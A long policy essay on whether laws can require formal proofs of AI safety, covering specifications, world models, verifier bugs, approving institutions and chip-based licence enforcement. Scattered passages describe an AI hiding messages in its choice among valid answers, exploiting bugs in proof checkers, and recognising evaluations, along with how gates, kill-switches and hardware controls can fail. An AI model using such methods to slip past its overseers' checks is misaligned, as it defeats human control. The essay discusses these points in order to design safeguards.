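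Dickson had predicted roughly this split. He expected AI to help with proofs, but saw little sign that it would soon help with specifications or models of the physical world. Tegmark and Omohundro also worried that AI might not be able to turn its own knowledge into readable code until it was an AGI, when it could be too late. In their second route, AI writes the program directly, so nobody has to decode a network. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such programs could compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. The new coding results don't settle this, because they concern tasks that programmers could already specify exactly.

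### The dispute over California's SB 1047

Californian lawmakers have argued over whether a safety standard amounted to a ban. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to regulate models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Under the early draft, a developer could avoid most of the bill's duties by making a "positive safety determination" before training. This required it to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability. Hazardous capabilities included making it much easier to build weapons that could cause mass casualties or to carry out cyberattacks causing $500 million of damage. The developer also had to account for changes others might make to the model after training.

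Dean Ball, who later proposed the safe harbour for certified developers, argued within days that the bill would in effect outlaw new open-source models. His argument was strong because the bill required developers to allow for later changes, and anyone can retrain an open model with results its developer can't predict.

But the draft did not ban models that failed to qualify. A developer that couldn't make the determination could still train its model if it took precautions, such as strong security and the ability to shut the model down. It had to hold back a release only if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

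Wiener accepted a series of amendments, and the final version dropped the determination and required developers to take "reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of whether people were using them in risky settings. Because the bill never took effect, nobody knows how many models its first draft would have kept off the market.

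By 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its newest model would help people make biological weapons, and it released the model with extra safeguards. It could hardly have made a positive safety determination for that model under the SB 1047 draft, but it might still have released it under the draft's other route. Critics were therefore probably right that leading developers would soon be unable to make the determination, but wrong to treat that as a ban on closed models. The Institute's Tier 3 has no second route, and it requires formal verification, which is much stricter than reasonably excluding a possibility. The charge of a de facto ban is therefore stronger against Tier 3 than it was against SB 1047.

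### Proving each answer instead of the model

Developers might avoid the difficulty of verifying a large network by verifying each of its outputs instead. Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) call this "proof-carrying output" in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*. In their scheme, a public authority publishes a formal rule φ, and an answer y to a question x complies if φ(x, y) = 1. The AI system supplies a proof of compliance with each answer, and an independent program checks the proof. Before acting on an answer, the user records it and its proof in a permanent log so that nobody can later deny or alter them.

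One of Avni and colleagues' three case studies is tax. Suppose the tax is 20% of any income above $10,000, and a person's signed documents show an income of $60,000. A system can prove that the bill is $10,000, but it can't produce a valid proof for $9,000, however it works and whether or not anyone trusts it. But if the documents understate the person's income, the wrong bill will pass the check. Avni and colleagues say their method doesn't cover false inputs, mistakes in the rule or free-form prose.

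A system could also hide information in its choice between valid answers. If 1,024 answers would all pass the check, the choice of one can carry ten bits, so a hundred such answers could carry a hidden message of about 125 characters. Ammann proposes requiring a further proof that the answer is the only correct one. The system can then only give that answer or decline, which carries at most one bit.

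Commenters on Ammann's essay wanted an estimate of how much useful work AI could still do under such conditions, and she doesn't give one. Omohundro replied to Hatfield-Dodds that an AI system which accepts only formal problems and returns only proven solutions could solve any problem people want solved just as well. This seems too strong. Translating a program into another language suits such a system, because the new program should do what the old one did, but nobody can write down formally what makes a letter of condolence or a negotiating strategy good. Even the examples in the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues vary a great deal in how checkable they are. Its specification for a medical system, to diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatment, describes the goal without making it easier to check.

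Hatfield-Dodds also objects that a safe tool can easily become an agent. Somebody can ask the tool for the best next action, send the action to a robot, and repeat. This is a serious problem if the proofs show only that each answer is correct, but less so if the robot also requires a proof of safety before each action, as with Omohundro's gates.

Whether proofs of this kind would satisfy the law depends on what the law counts as the AI system. The Institute's standards require formal verification that "the system meets required specifications". If the system is the network alone, no developer can comply. If it also includes a gate that controls everything the network can do, a developer could prove properties of the gate without explaining the network. Dalrymple and colleagues would accept this, since their guarantees can cover an AI system whose workings nobody understands.

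### Narrower uses, or an intended ban

A company could also stop selling general agents and use its models for tasks that engineers know how to specify. Ammann thinks guaranteed safe AI suits power grids, supply chains and some research and development. A language model might propose changes to a grid's output every minute, while a verified controller blocks any that would overload a line. The product would no longer be general, so it could drop to a lower tier even though the model inside it was general. Ammann hopes developers could build enough of these products to cover much of the economy.

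One critic of Ammann's essay, who had attended the workshop that produced the guaranteed safe AI paper, complained that advocates talk about well-understood, closed domains when they discuss feasibility, but say that current and near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees when they discuss importance. The complaint applies to a proof requirement for general agents. A grid controller that is proven safe is worth having and could limit the damage from a cyberattack, but it provides no guarantee about an agent that works with email, software and people.

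The Future of Life Institute could accept this and defend the ban. It argues that controllable tools can deliver almost all the benefits companies expect from AGI, so the public would lose little by waiting. It also wrote in 2025 that AI might soon be able to write powerful programs in a form people can verify, which suggests it expected a short wait. Progress in theorem proving supports that hope for ordinary software, but the difficulties with harm, human behaviour and neural networks could last much longer.

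A ban would withdraw products that people already use, so a legislature that wants one should vote for it knowingly. To keep general agents on sale, a legislature could require formal proofs only for the parts that engineers can specify, such as the sandbox, the gate and the kill-switch, and cap the remaining risk. Developers could start on those proofs now, but they would still need other evidence about what an agent might do with the access its gate allows.

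## Who would approve the specifications, world models and verifiers?

Even a proof about a kill-switch needs somebody to approve its definitions. Suppose a developer proves that its system stops within one second of a valid command. Assessors can confirm the proof with a checker, but they still have to decide whether "stops" covers copies of the system on other companies' computers, and whether the developer may assume that the command gets through. The proof can't settle either point, because it takes the specification S and the world model W as given.

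Anyone who accepts the proof but still thinks the system is dangerous must dispute the world model or the specification. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann expects that as AI makes proofs plentiful, trust will depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions. People will then need to audit these carefully, which Ammann expects to become the main problem.

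### Which level a law could demand

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 and specifications from 0 to 7. A higher level would provide more safety if someone could build it. The scales are independent, so a system could rank low on one and high on the other.

| Level | World model | Specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | None |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Human judges go by their intuitions and preferences |
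| 2 | Causal models generated by machine learning and tested against models people have made | Ordinary language, interpreted by an AI system that nobody can inspect |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound simplifications of physical laws | Formal logic, with neural networks linking some human concepts to the physical world |
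| 5 | None needed, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Rules that AI assembles from parts, all of which people have audited |
| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety properties |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in every context |

Even a simple proof can reach Level 5 for world models. The proof that x² + x is always even does so because it holds whatever is happening outside the computer. But whether an action injures somebody depends on the world, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that engineers can write accurate models of users or economies by hand. They would build these models with machine learning, and the models would usually reach Level 2 or 3. Reaching Level 4 would take an immense amount of computation.

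For an agent that deals with people, Level 3 is therefore about the most a law could require of the world model. The law would then have to specify which experts qualify. Level 3 also looks realistic for the specification of a kill-switch or a sandbox. Level 5 is a better target for broader rules, since AI could do most of the writing. A legislature could set different levels for different parts of a system, for example a stricter one for its sensors than for its model of human behaviour.

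Verifiers have their own scale, from 0 to 10, and Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need at least Level 8. A law that required only a "formal proof" would set a high level for the verifier but no minimum level for the specification or the world model. A developer could comply with a Level 2 specification, in which an inscrutable AI system interprets "do no harm". The proof would then show only that the product never does anything that system would classify as harmful.

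### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories order custom DNA by sending a supplier the sequence they want, written in the letters A, C, G and T. A law could bar synthesis machines from making any sequence that shares 50 letters in a row with the genome of a pathogen on an official list. An engineer could state that rule exactly and prove that a machine's software follows it. The proof would show that the software compares every order with the list correctly, but not that the list is complete.

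Dalrymple and colleagues propose something more ambitious. Their specification would reject sequences that could help to produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other harmful substances, and accept sequences that could benefit health. Their world model would describe how molecular structure relates to disease. For each sequence d, an AI system would have to verify something like

P(d contributes to harm, according to W) ≤ ε,

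where ε is a deliberately cautious limit.

The specification could be wrong even if the biology is right. A gene from a flu virus might help somebody make a weapon or a vaccine, so the rule as worded would both reject and accept it. Somebody has to decide which half of the rule takes priority. The rule also applies to each sequence separately, so if a customer divided an order among several suppliers, each supplier could hold a valid proof that its own piece was below the limit.

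It might take a biologist to spot mistakes in the world model. DNA encodes proteins in three-letter units, with 61 units for 20 building blocks, or about three each. A protein 100 blocks long can therefore be encoded in roughly 5 × 10⁴⁷ ways, and a model that recognised only the natural DNA sequence would miss nearly all of them. DNA suppliers can compare the proteins instead, but AI can redesign those too. In October 2025 researchers led by Microsoft reported that some AI-redesigned versions of known toxins had got past screening software. After an update, the software still missed about 3% of the versions most likely to work. Better physics would not be enough to fix this, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells, as Dalrymple and colleagues note.

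The proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the machine, so it makes the sequence the software approved. A body approving such proofs would therefore need virologists, security engineers and people who know how customers place orders, but very few people to check the logic.

### Where verified systems have failed

The bugs found in ordinary verified software have mostly been in parts that the proof relies on but doesn't cover. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three systems in which several computers cooperate to store data or process requests, and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the layer that connects the proven program to the network and the disk, two in the specifications, and three in the verification tools. In more than eight months, they found none in the proven protocols, the rules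 by which the computers coordinate, although mature unverified systems have many bugs there.

Several of the bugs came from wrong assumptions about the world outside the program. One system assumed that the network never loses or repeats messages, but sent them by a method that can do both. Another crashed in code generated from a proven program because the proof did not cover how much memory the program would need.

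One of the specification bugs led to a dispute about what a standard property covers. A network can deliver the same request twice, so a server has to detect repeats. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this safeguard in one system by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification because the specification did not cover repeats. The developers replied that they knew this, and that the standard property they had proved did not, as they understood it, include handling repeats. Two groups of specialists had read the name of a well-known property differently, so a law that required the property by name would leave a court to decide what it covered.

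These were three research prototypes, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. But *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) reports a similar pattern in much more widely used code. Verification found no new memory-safety vulnerabilities, but writing the specifications exposed missing and incorrect safety notes in the documentation.

People can also weaken a specification on purpose. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) describes how an organisation whose code fails verification shortly before a release may be tempted to relax the specification until the proof passes, instead of fixing the code. This is hard to detect because it looks like engineering judgement. The article recommends reviewing changes to a specification as strictly as changes to code. A developer waiting for permission to sell an AI system would face the same temptation, which is a good reason not to let developers approve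 their own specifications.

### What a small checker leaves out

A proof checker can be tiny because it needs no information about the subject. One common rule allows a proof to conclude B from A and "if A then B". A proof might use this rule to conclude "the gate is closed" from "the power is off" and "if the power is off then the gate is closed". The checker substitutes these statements for A and B and compares the result with the proof, symbol by symbol. It would do the same if the words were nonsense, so it can't detect a bad definition of "closed".

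People also have to trust the software around the checker. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes AI agents that built verified checkers for the output of other programs. The project still had to trust several compilers, as well as parsers that no human had read. The parsers turn text into a form the checker can use. Reviewers found defects in the specifications, including some in published standards. They also found a spurious proof that depended on two trusted components reading the same text. The project built two checkers for each format so that a mistake in one would show up as a disagreement between them. This works less well for specifications, because both versions can contain the same misunderstanding.

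Even commercial tools have such bugs. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports several in major products that engineers rely on to approve chip designs. Some of these bugs could have let a faulty design pass, but the products' makers have since fixed them. A developer that wanted to keep its model secret might use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the evidence. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports 13 bugs in four sets of tools for these proofs, seven of which could undermine the guarantee that only true statements pass.

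*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* expresses some doubt that bugs in verification tools are very dangerous in practice. That doubt seems reasonable for honest mistakes, since a bug in the checker does harm only if it coincides with an error in the program. It seems less reasonable if a capable AI system writes the proofs, because the system might find the bug and exploit it. An authority could require two independently written checkers and offer a reward for any false proof that gets past them.

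### Authorities, standards bodies, private regulators and auditors

A law could give the work of approval to several kinds of institution.

| Approver | Who pays | Who can revoke approval | Who bears the blame for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| National authority | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | The authority, subject to the courts | Officials and ministers, mainly politically |
| Standards body | Taxpayers for the standard; developers for tests against it | The body can withdraw a standard or certificate, but needs a law behind it to stop a release | The body, mainly through lost reputation |
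| Licensed private regulators | Developers, as customers | The private regulator; the government can also cancel its licence | The private regulator, if the law lets victims sue it |
| Independent auditors | Usually the developer, sometimes donors | An auditor can withdraw its opinion, but only a regulator can act on it | The auditor, if a court finds it negligent |

A national authority has the clearest power to revoke approval, but people harmed by something it approved may be unable to sue it. In 1984 the US Supreme Court ruled that people harmed by a fire on an airliner could not sue the government over how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the plane. An authority may also depend on the company it supervises. The FAA let Boeing's employees do much of the safety assessment for the 737 MAX. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly within seconds if a new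 flight-control system wrongly pushed the nose down. When it did, two crews could not regain control, and 346 people died. Boeing's mistake was partly in its model of human behaviour, and assessors of an AI system would have to catch similar mistakes.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the obvious standards body for the job. It publishes exact rules for encryption, and companies pay accredited laboratories to test products against them. But in 2006 NIST approved a random-number generator with a serious weakness. A year later, two Microsoft cryptographers showed that whoever chose the generator's constants could have kept a secret way to predict its output. NIST moved to withdraw it only in 2014, after leaked documents suggested that the National Security Agency had planted the weakness. Even a flawless proof that a program followed the standard would not have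 removed the weakness.

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed licensed private regulators in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would set the outcomes it wanted and license companies to achieve them, and each developer would have to buy regulation from one of these companies. As with Ball's certifiers, competition could reward the most lenient company, so the government would need to identify lenient regulators before a catastrophe happened.

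The European Union has a similar system for medical devices, in which manufacturers choose and pay a private certifier. One certifier, TÜV Rheinland, approved the quality controls of a French company that was filling breast implants with industrial silicone. In 2021, eleven years after the fraud came to light, a Paris appeal court held that TÜV had been negligent.

Auditors have the least power. METR could publish its criticism of Anthropic's risk report, but it could not have stopped a release. In January 2026 a new nonprofit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of AI companies. They range from a time-limited audit to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. The levels measure how thoroughly auditors have checked a claim, so a company could in principle score highly for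 meeting a weak specification.

Formal proof makes it easier to divide the work among these institutions. Anyone can run a checker and get the same answer, so it matters little whether a private company or an official does it. Choosing the specification and world model takes judgement, and developers would most like to influence that choice. A public body could therefore approve specifications and world models while private firms competed to produce and check proofs. That body would still have trouble hiring, because many of the people able to judge an AI specification work for the companies that would submit one.

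How well any of this works could depend on staff numbers. Ball observes that developers update their models almost weekly, and concludes that governments should regulate the company instead of each model. If twenty models each changed weekly and each change took ten working days of an assessor's time, approval would occupy about 47 people full-time. With a proof requirement, a developer could submit a new proof against the old specification and world model, and assessors would have nothing new to judge unless the update gave the system new uses. This is an advantage over a safety case, whose argument assessors may have to reread after an update.

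Governments could build on existing bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which had an annual budget of about £66 million in 2025 and is among the best-funded of its kind. But its expertise is mainly in testing AI models, and approving a world model of virology or the power grid, for example, would require different specialists.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that explicit specifications make democratic oversight easier, because regulators and outsiders can examine and debate them. In other dangerous industries, a developer has to state the assumptions behind its risk estimate, and the regulator can reject any that society doesn't accept. Nobody outside a company can examine its assumptions if it trains and tests its systems in secret.

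The claim is right about specialists. Outsiders could find the flaw in NIST's random-number standard because NIST had published the standard, though NIST then took years to act. The claim is weaker for everyone else, because formal descriptions are long. Omohundro reports that they are typically four to ten times as long as informal ones, so a 50-page rulebook would become 200 to 500 pages of logic. Most citizens and legislators would have to rely on a plain-language summary, and someone would have to vouch for its accuracy.

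Some specifications can't be fully public. A complete list of dangerous DNA sequences would help suppliers screen orders, but it would also help anyone who wanted to make a weapon. Independent experts could inspect the list in confidence, but the public would then have to trust the experts.

No proof can determine the acceptable level of risk. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, ARIA (2024), invited research on ways for diverse groups to deliberate together about specifications and risk thresholds. Ammann, whose programme is part of ARIA, is also interested in mathematical methods of combining people's preferences. The choice of method can change the limit greatly. Suppose three groups would accept a yearly risk of one in a thousand, one in ten thousand and one in a million. Taking the median gives a limit of one in ten thousand, taking the average gives about one in 2,700, and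 requiring everyone to agree gives one in a million, which is about 370 times lower than the average.

The law would also need a way to amend specifications. If drivers report ice on roads that a proof assumes are dry, an authority should be able to suspend approval the same day. Relaxing a specification is riskier than suspending approval, so the law could require notice, published reasons and outside review first. A time limit on emergency suspensions would make it harder for officials to use them against a company they disliked.

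An institution also has to be willing to act on the result. Ammann notes that a proof is of little use unless other parties will rely on it, and that they need good reason to believe it applies to the system actually in use.

### ARIA's change of plan

ARIA's £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, was more ambitious at first than it is now. The original plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would let another AI system act only within agreed specifications. Frontier models would help experts write a mathematical description of something like a power grid, and teams of people would audit the description. Dalrymple, also the lead author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, hoped that a working example would persuade scientists around the world that AI with quantitative guarantees was practical.

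In late 2025 ARIA stopped an £18 million award for machine-learning research just before applications closed, and later moved the money into verification tools. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said the competition would probably have had no winner, because ordinary AI models seemed likely to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon anyway. ARIA then cancelled the next round of funding for applications in physical systems. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

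Ammann has since taken over as director. In her May 2026 plan, she describes timely international agreement on gatekeepers as less likely and emphasises making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. A good precedent for this is an American military research programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

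Cybersecurity also has some of the easiest specifications to write, so the new plan avoids much of the difficulty of approving models of human behaviour. Such models can take a lot of work even for a single industry with fairly orderly procedures. To model drug supply chains for one of ARIA's earlier projects, a team interviewed more than 80 people who work in them.

### The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence

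The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, a new nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, aims to supply better definitions of safety. Its founders are the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan and the AI safety researcher Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI to start it. They aim to state safety goals exactly, work out which are achievable under given assumptions, and invent mechanisms that achieve them. They also plan to study whether guarantees still hold when people combine several systems, and may set up a group on legal mechanisms.

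Their example is modern cryptography, which replaced vague ideas of secrecy with precise definitions. Goldwasser and Silvio Micali did some of the founding work in the 1980s. In one standard definition, an attacker chooses two messages, sees one of them in encrypted form and guesses which it is. The encryption is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can do noticeably better than chance, so that

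P(correct guess) ≈ 1/2.

Cryptographers could agree on this definition partly because it doesn't depend on who the attacker is or what the messages mean. Researchers may find equally clean definitions for limits on what an AI system can access, with the system treated as the attacker. They are less likely to find them for harmful medical advice or dangerous DNA, because someone would still have to approve a model of patients and cells.

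## Can chips enforce a proof requirement?

Once assessors have approved a specification, a world model and a proof, something still has to stop developers from running unapproved systems. Tegmark and Omohundro want chips to do this. "Hardware enforcement" can mean several things, some much closer to existing technology than others.

A proof-checking chip would itself check the proof supplied with a program before running the program, as Tegmark and Omohundro proposed. A licence-checking chip would run only programs that a regulator had signed after examining their proofs. A reporting chip would run any program but produce a signed record of what it had run or where it was, and people would have to act on that record.

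A proof-checking chip would leave officials the least discretion, since they could neither block a program with a valid proof nor approve one without. However, the chip would need more than the checker. It would also need a specification and world model signed by some authority, so that users couldn't substitute ones that make safety easier to prove. A leading AI model also runs on many chips at once, so no single chip holds the whole system that the proof covers. The practical debate is about licences and reports, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) does not include a proof-checking chip among the 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI that it surveys.

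### From approval to refusal

Suppose a law requires licence-checking chips in data centres, and a developer wants to run a new agent. The developer submits the program, specification, world model and proof. Assessors judge the specification and world model, and run the proof checker.

If the program is approved, the regulator signs it. The regulator first puts the file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing one weight in a model changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same fingerprint. The regulator then uses a secret key to sign the fingerprint along with any conditions, such as an expiry date or a maximum number of chips, and this signed message is the licence. The manufacturer has built the matching public key into every chip, so each chip can check the signature but can't forge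 one.

The next step is attestation, which gives the regulator evidence that the developer's chips check licences. Each chip contains a unique secret key, fixed at manufacture. When the chip starts up, it confirms that its control software carries the manufacturer's signature, then uses the key to sign a statement describing that software. A counterfeit chip has no valid key, and a genuine chip running altered software would produce a statement that doesn't match the software the manufacturer signed.

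When the developer loads the agent, the chip computes the file's fingerprint, compares it with the one in the licence, and checks the regulator's signature and conditions. The agent runs only if every check passes; otherwise the chip keeps its main circuits locked.

The chip does not check the proof itself, so the regulator could accept a safety case or test results instead without any change to the hardware. But the chip would also accept a dangerous program that the regulator had signed by mistake. Retraining a model also changes its fingerprint, so the developer would need a new licence after every update. A proof about the gate around the model would avoid this. The regulator would sign the gate, and the developer could replace the model freely, provided the chip ran it only inside the gate.

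### Guarantee processors and offline licences

James Petrie and colleagues have proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, which could do all of this. As Ansari describes it, a small "guarantee processor" sits with the AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. Everything that enters or leaves the chip passes through this processor, so it can count operations, check licences and encrypt data. If sensors detect someone breaking into the enclosure, the processor erases its secrets or permanently disables the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

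The guarantees are "flexible" because authorised bodies can change the rules after the chip is sold. Chips take years to design and replace, and a sensible rule in 2026 may be useless by 2030. But a government that could change the rules alone might add one that blocks a rival country's programs. Petrie and colleagues suggest that operating licences could require approval from all, or a majority, of a chosen group of governments.

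Offline licensing is simpler. In another of Petrie's designs, the chip has an allowance that falls as it works. To renew it, the chip generates a random number, and the licensor signs a licence containing that number and a new allowance. The chip checks the signature and tops up its allowance. Each renewal uses a new random number, so the chip's owner can't reuse an old licence. The licence is short enough to carry into a data centre on a memory stick, so the chip can stay offline. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops working. In a version from the research institute RAND, it slows to 1% of its normal performance instead. Intel has already sold a product that uses licences to switch on extra features in its processors.

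An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At full speed, it would use up an allowance of 10²² operations in about 116 days. With that allowance each, 100,000 chips could perform 10²⁷ operations, the Future of Life Institute's limit for training a single model. But nobody could tell from the totals whether the owner had trained one model at the limit or ten models at a tenth of it. To enforce a limit on each model, the chips would have to record which program each operation belonged to, and somebody would have to combine the records without counting anything twice.

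An allowance doesn't require any evidence of safety. Offline licensing enforces a proof requirement only if the licensor refuses to renew allowances for chips running unapproved programs. To do that, the licensor needs trustworthy information about which programs the chips run.

### What a guarantee processor can establish

According to Ansari, a guarantee processor could support claims about how much computing power a training run used, which data went into it, some of the training techniques, and the conditions in which a developer deployed the model. It could also support some claims about what a developer did not do. For example, if a data centre's counters show that its chips performed 10²⁶ operations in a year, and the developer can account for 97% of them, any undeclared training run there that year used at most 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

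*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that outside auditors could use the same technology to evaluate a model without direct access to its weights. The hardware would certify the score that a model with a particular fingerprint received on a particular test. A developer then couldn't send auditors a cautious version of its model and sell a different one.

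None of this proves that the model is safe. If the hardware certifies that a model refused 98% of requests for help with weapons, the result is genuine, but the test may have been too easy or the model may have recognised that it was being tested. The guarantee processor can identify the system that a proof covers, but it can't supply the proof or check whether the specification and world model behind it are sound. Identifying the system is still useful, because a valid proof gives no protection if the developer is running a different program.

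Nvidia's H100 chip already does some of this. It has a trusted execution environment, a protected area that keeps programs and data private even from the machine's owner and can produce attestations. In April 2026 Ansari reported that this protection did not yet cover workloads spread across several AI chips, though Nvidia had indicated that a later generation would add this. Training a leading model takes hundreds or thousands of chips, so the H100's protection is better suited to checking a small test than a whole training run.

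### How ready the hardware is

Ansari rates each of the 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. Many have more than one rating because a basic version exists but a secure one does not.

| Rating | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Products or working prototypes exist | Cloud companies' billing records; suspending cloud customers; coarse monitoring of power use; physical inspection; export controls |
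| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Identity checks on cloud customers; a registry of chips; location checks in software |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but with no working prototype | Counting operations on the chip; proof of how a developer trained a model; FlexHEG; off-switches; licences that hardware enforces |
| Speculative | A concept with no clear route to building it | Training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval; chips with built-in limits on networking |

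Nine of the mechanisms can be deployed now in at least one form, but they mostly monitor chips or work through companies and officials. Of the six mechanisms for verifying a developer's claims, only physical inspection is ready. The mechanisms that treaties would need most, such as on-chip counting, proof of training and off-switches, are among the least mature. Ansari took the more cautious view where sources disagreed and based the ratings on published research, so unpublished work at chip companies might be further along.

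A government can do more with existing tools when it enforces a proof requirement at home, where it has inspectors and courts. It could publish a list of approved systems and order cloud companies to suspend any customer who runs an unlisted one. Developers could still move to a foreign provider or use their own machines, and cloud companies can't yet verify a workload in detail without seeing the customer's code or data. But such an order would cover much commercial use without waiting for a new generation of chips.

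Petrie's off-switch design might need only a small share of a chip's transistors. Each security block uses up to 40,000, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. FlexHEG's overhead is harder to estimate because its processor handles all the chip's traffic, and Ansari found no published figure for how much this would slow the chip down.

Time is a bigger problem than money. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip counting, and another four years to get it into enough of the world's data centres. If they started in January 2027, the system would be in place between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Governments have the most influence while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari thinks that concentration may end at about the same time.

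No enclosure will keep out every attacker forever. The trusted execution environments in ordinary processors have repeatedly had security flaws, and a government with physical possession of a chip is a much more capable attacker than a company looking for a shortcut. Ansari therefore recommends hardware that reveals tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, rather than hardware meant to make it impossible.

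That standard works better for limits on training than for rules about deployment. If a prohibited training run takes 116 days, monthly inspections give officials at least three chances to find a broken seal before it finishes. But someone who has broken into a chip and stolen a finished model could start running it within minutes. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted devices that physically could not perform a forbidden act, while tamper-evident chips offer only a good chance of catching the person responsible.

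### Chips already in use

A requirement for new chips would not affect old ones. Suppose data centres have the equivalent of ten million H100s when the rule takes effect, and the world's computing power then doubles every year, with all the growth coming from compliant chips. After four years, the old chips would provide only about 6% of the total. But 10,000 of them, or one in a thousand, could perform 10²⁶ operations in 116 days at full speed, or in about 290 days at 40% of full speed, which is more typical of large training runs.

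Owners could add some functions through software. Ansari notes that the H100's protected area could support location checks. Petrie's off-switches can't be added through software because they are part of the chip's circuits. Governments would have to find the remaining chips through sales records, registries and inspections. Ten thousand H100s use roughly 14 megawatts, as much as about 10,000 American homes, so a cluster of that size is hard to hide from an electricity company. But power use alone doesn't distinguish AI training from climate simulation, so inspectors would still have to visit.

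### Computing power as the trigger

If licence-checking chips required a signature for every program, scientists would have to get approval for each new weather simulation, so a law would need to exempt ordinary work. The Future of Life Institute's proof requirement applies to systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent, but a chip can't measure those qualities. It can count operations, which makes computing power the obvious trigger for automatic enforcement.

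The Institute's ban begins at 10²⁷ operations for training or 10²⁰ operations per second for running, and Aguirre sets the same caps. A cluster performing 10²⁰ operations per second would take about 116 days to reach 10²⁷. A legislature could set a lower threshold for requiring a proof.

Recent models have made any such threshold much less reliable. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Some of them advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. The models under 10²⁶ fall below the threshold in California's SB 53 and used less than a tenth of the training operations at which the Institute's ban begins. They would also meet the training limit in Aguirre's safe harbour, which covers systems that use at most a tenth of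 the capped computing power, but to qualify they would have to meet its limit on running too.

Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. If algorithms become g times as efficient each year, a model that takes C operations to train today will take

C / gᵗ

operations after t years. With g = 3, a model that now takes 10²⁷ operations would take about 1.1 × 10²⁶ in two years and 1.2 × 10²⁵ in four. A regulator could cut the threshold threefold every year to keep up, but the rule would then affect more and more people. A thousand H100s can perform 10²⁵ operations in about 290 days at 40% of full speed, and many universities and medium-sized companies could rent that many.

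Developers can also keep a training run below the threshold on purpose. Ansari lists four methods from earlier research. A developer can fine-tune an existing model, transfer abilities from a larger model to a smaller one, enlarge a model after its initial training, or have the model do more computation when people use it. A cap on running a system addresses only the last method.

Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company needs a lot of it to run the experiments that lead to a frontier model, even if the final training run is fairly small. A law could therefore cover every company that controls more than a certain number of advanced chips, and require it to have each new model tested for dangerous capabilities. Models that reached a set level of capability would need a proof. People would decide which systems to approve, and the chips would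 only enforce that list. These triggers are better than the size of one training run, but they give up much of the automatic enforcement that made hardware attractive.

### Who holds the key

A country that buys licence-checking chips has to trust whoever issues the licences. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political, because whoever can switch off the chips has leverage over every country that depends on them. After the export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026, a foreign hospital might reasonably fear that Washington could switch off its computers too.

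In August 2025, Nvidia argued that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). An attacker who stole the licensor's key could approve any program. If every chip needed a new allowance once a month, an accidental shutdown of the licensing office would stop all the chips within a month.

Advocates reply that no single body needs to hold the whole key. Cryptographers can split a key among n parties so that any k of them can sign together. An attacker who wants to approve a forbidden program then has to corrupt k parties, while blocking a legitimate one takes n − k + 1 refusals. With seven governments and a threshold of five, five would have to agree to a licence and three could block it. The two numbers always add up to

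k + (n − k + 1) = n + 1,

which is eight here. So a higher threshold makes wrongful approval harder but wrongful shutdown easier. Splitting the key reduces the power of any one government, but designers still have to choose which mistake they fear more.

Nvidia also said that there is no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor. This criticism is weaker against a publicly known mechanism. Petrie and colleagues recommend open-source designs for the guarantee processor so that outsiders can look for flaws. Openness answers the complaint about secrecy, but Nvidia is still right that an off-switch gives attackers another target.

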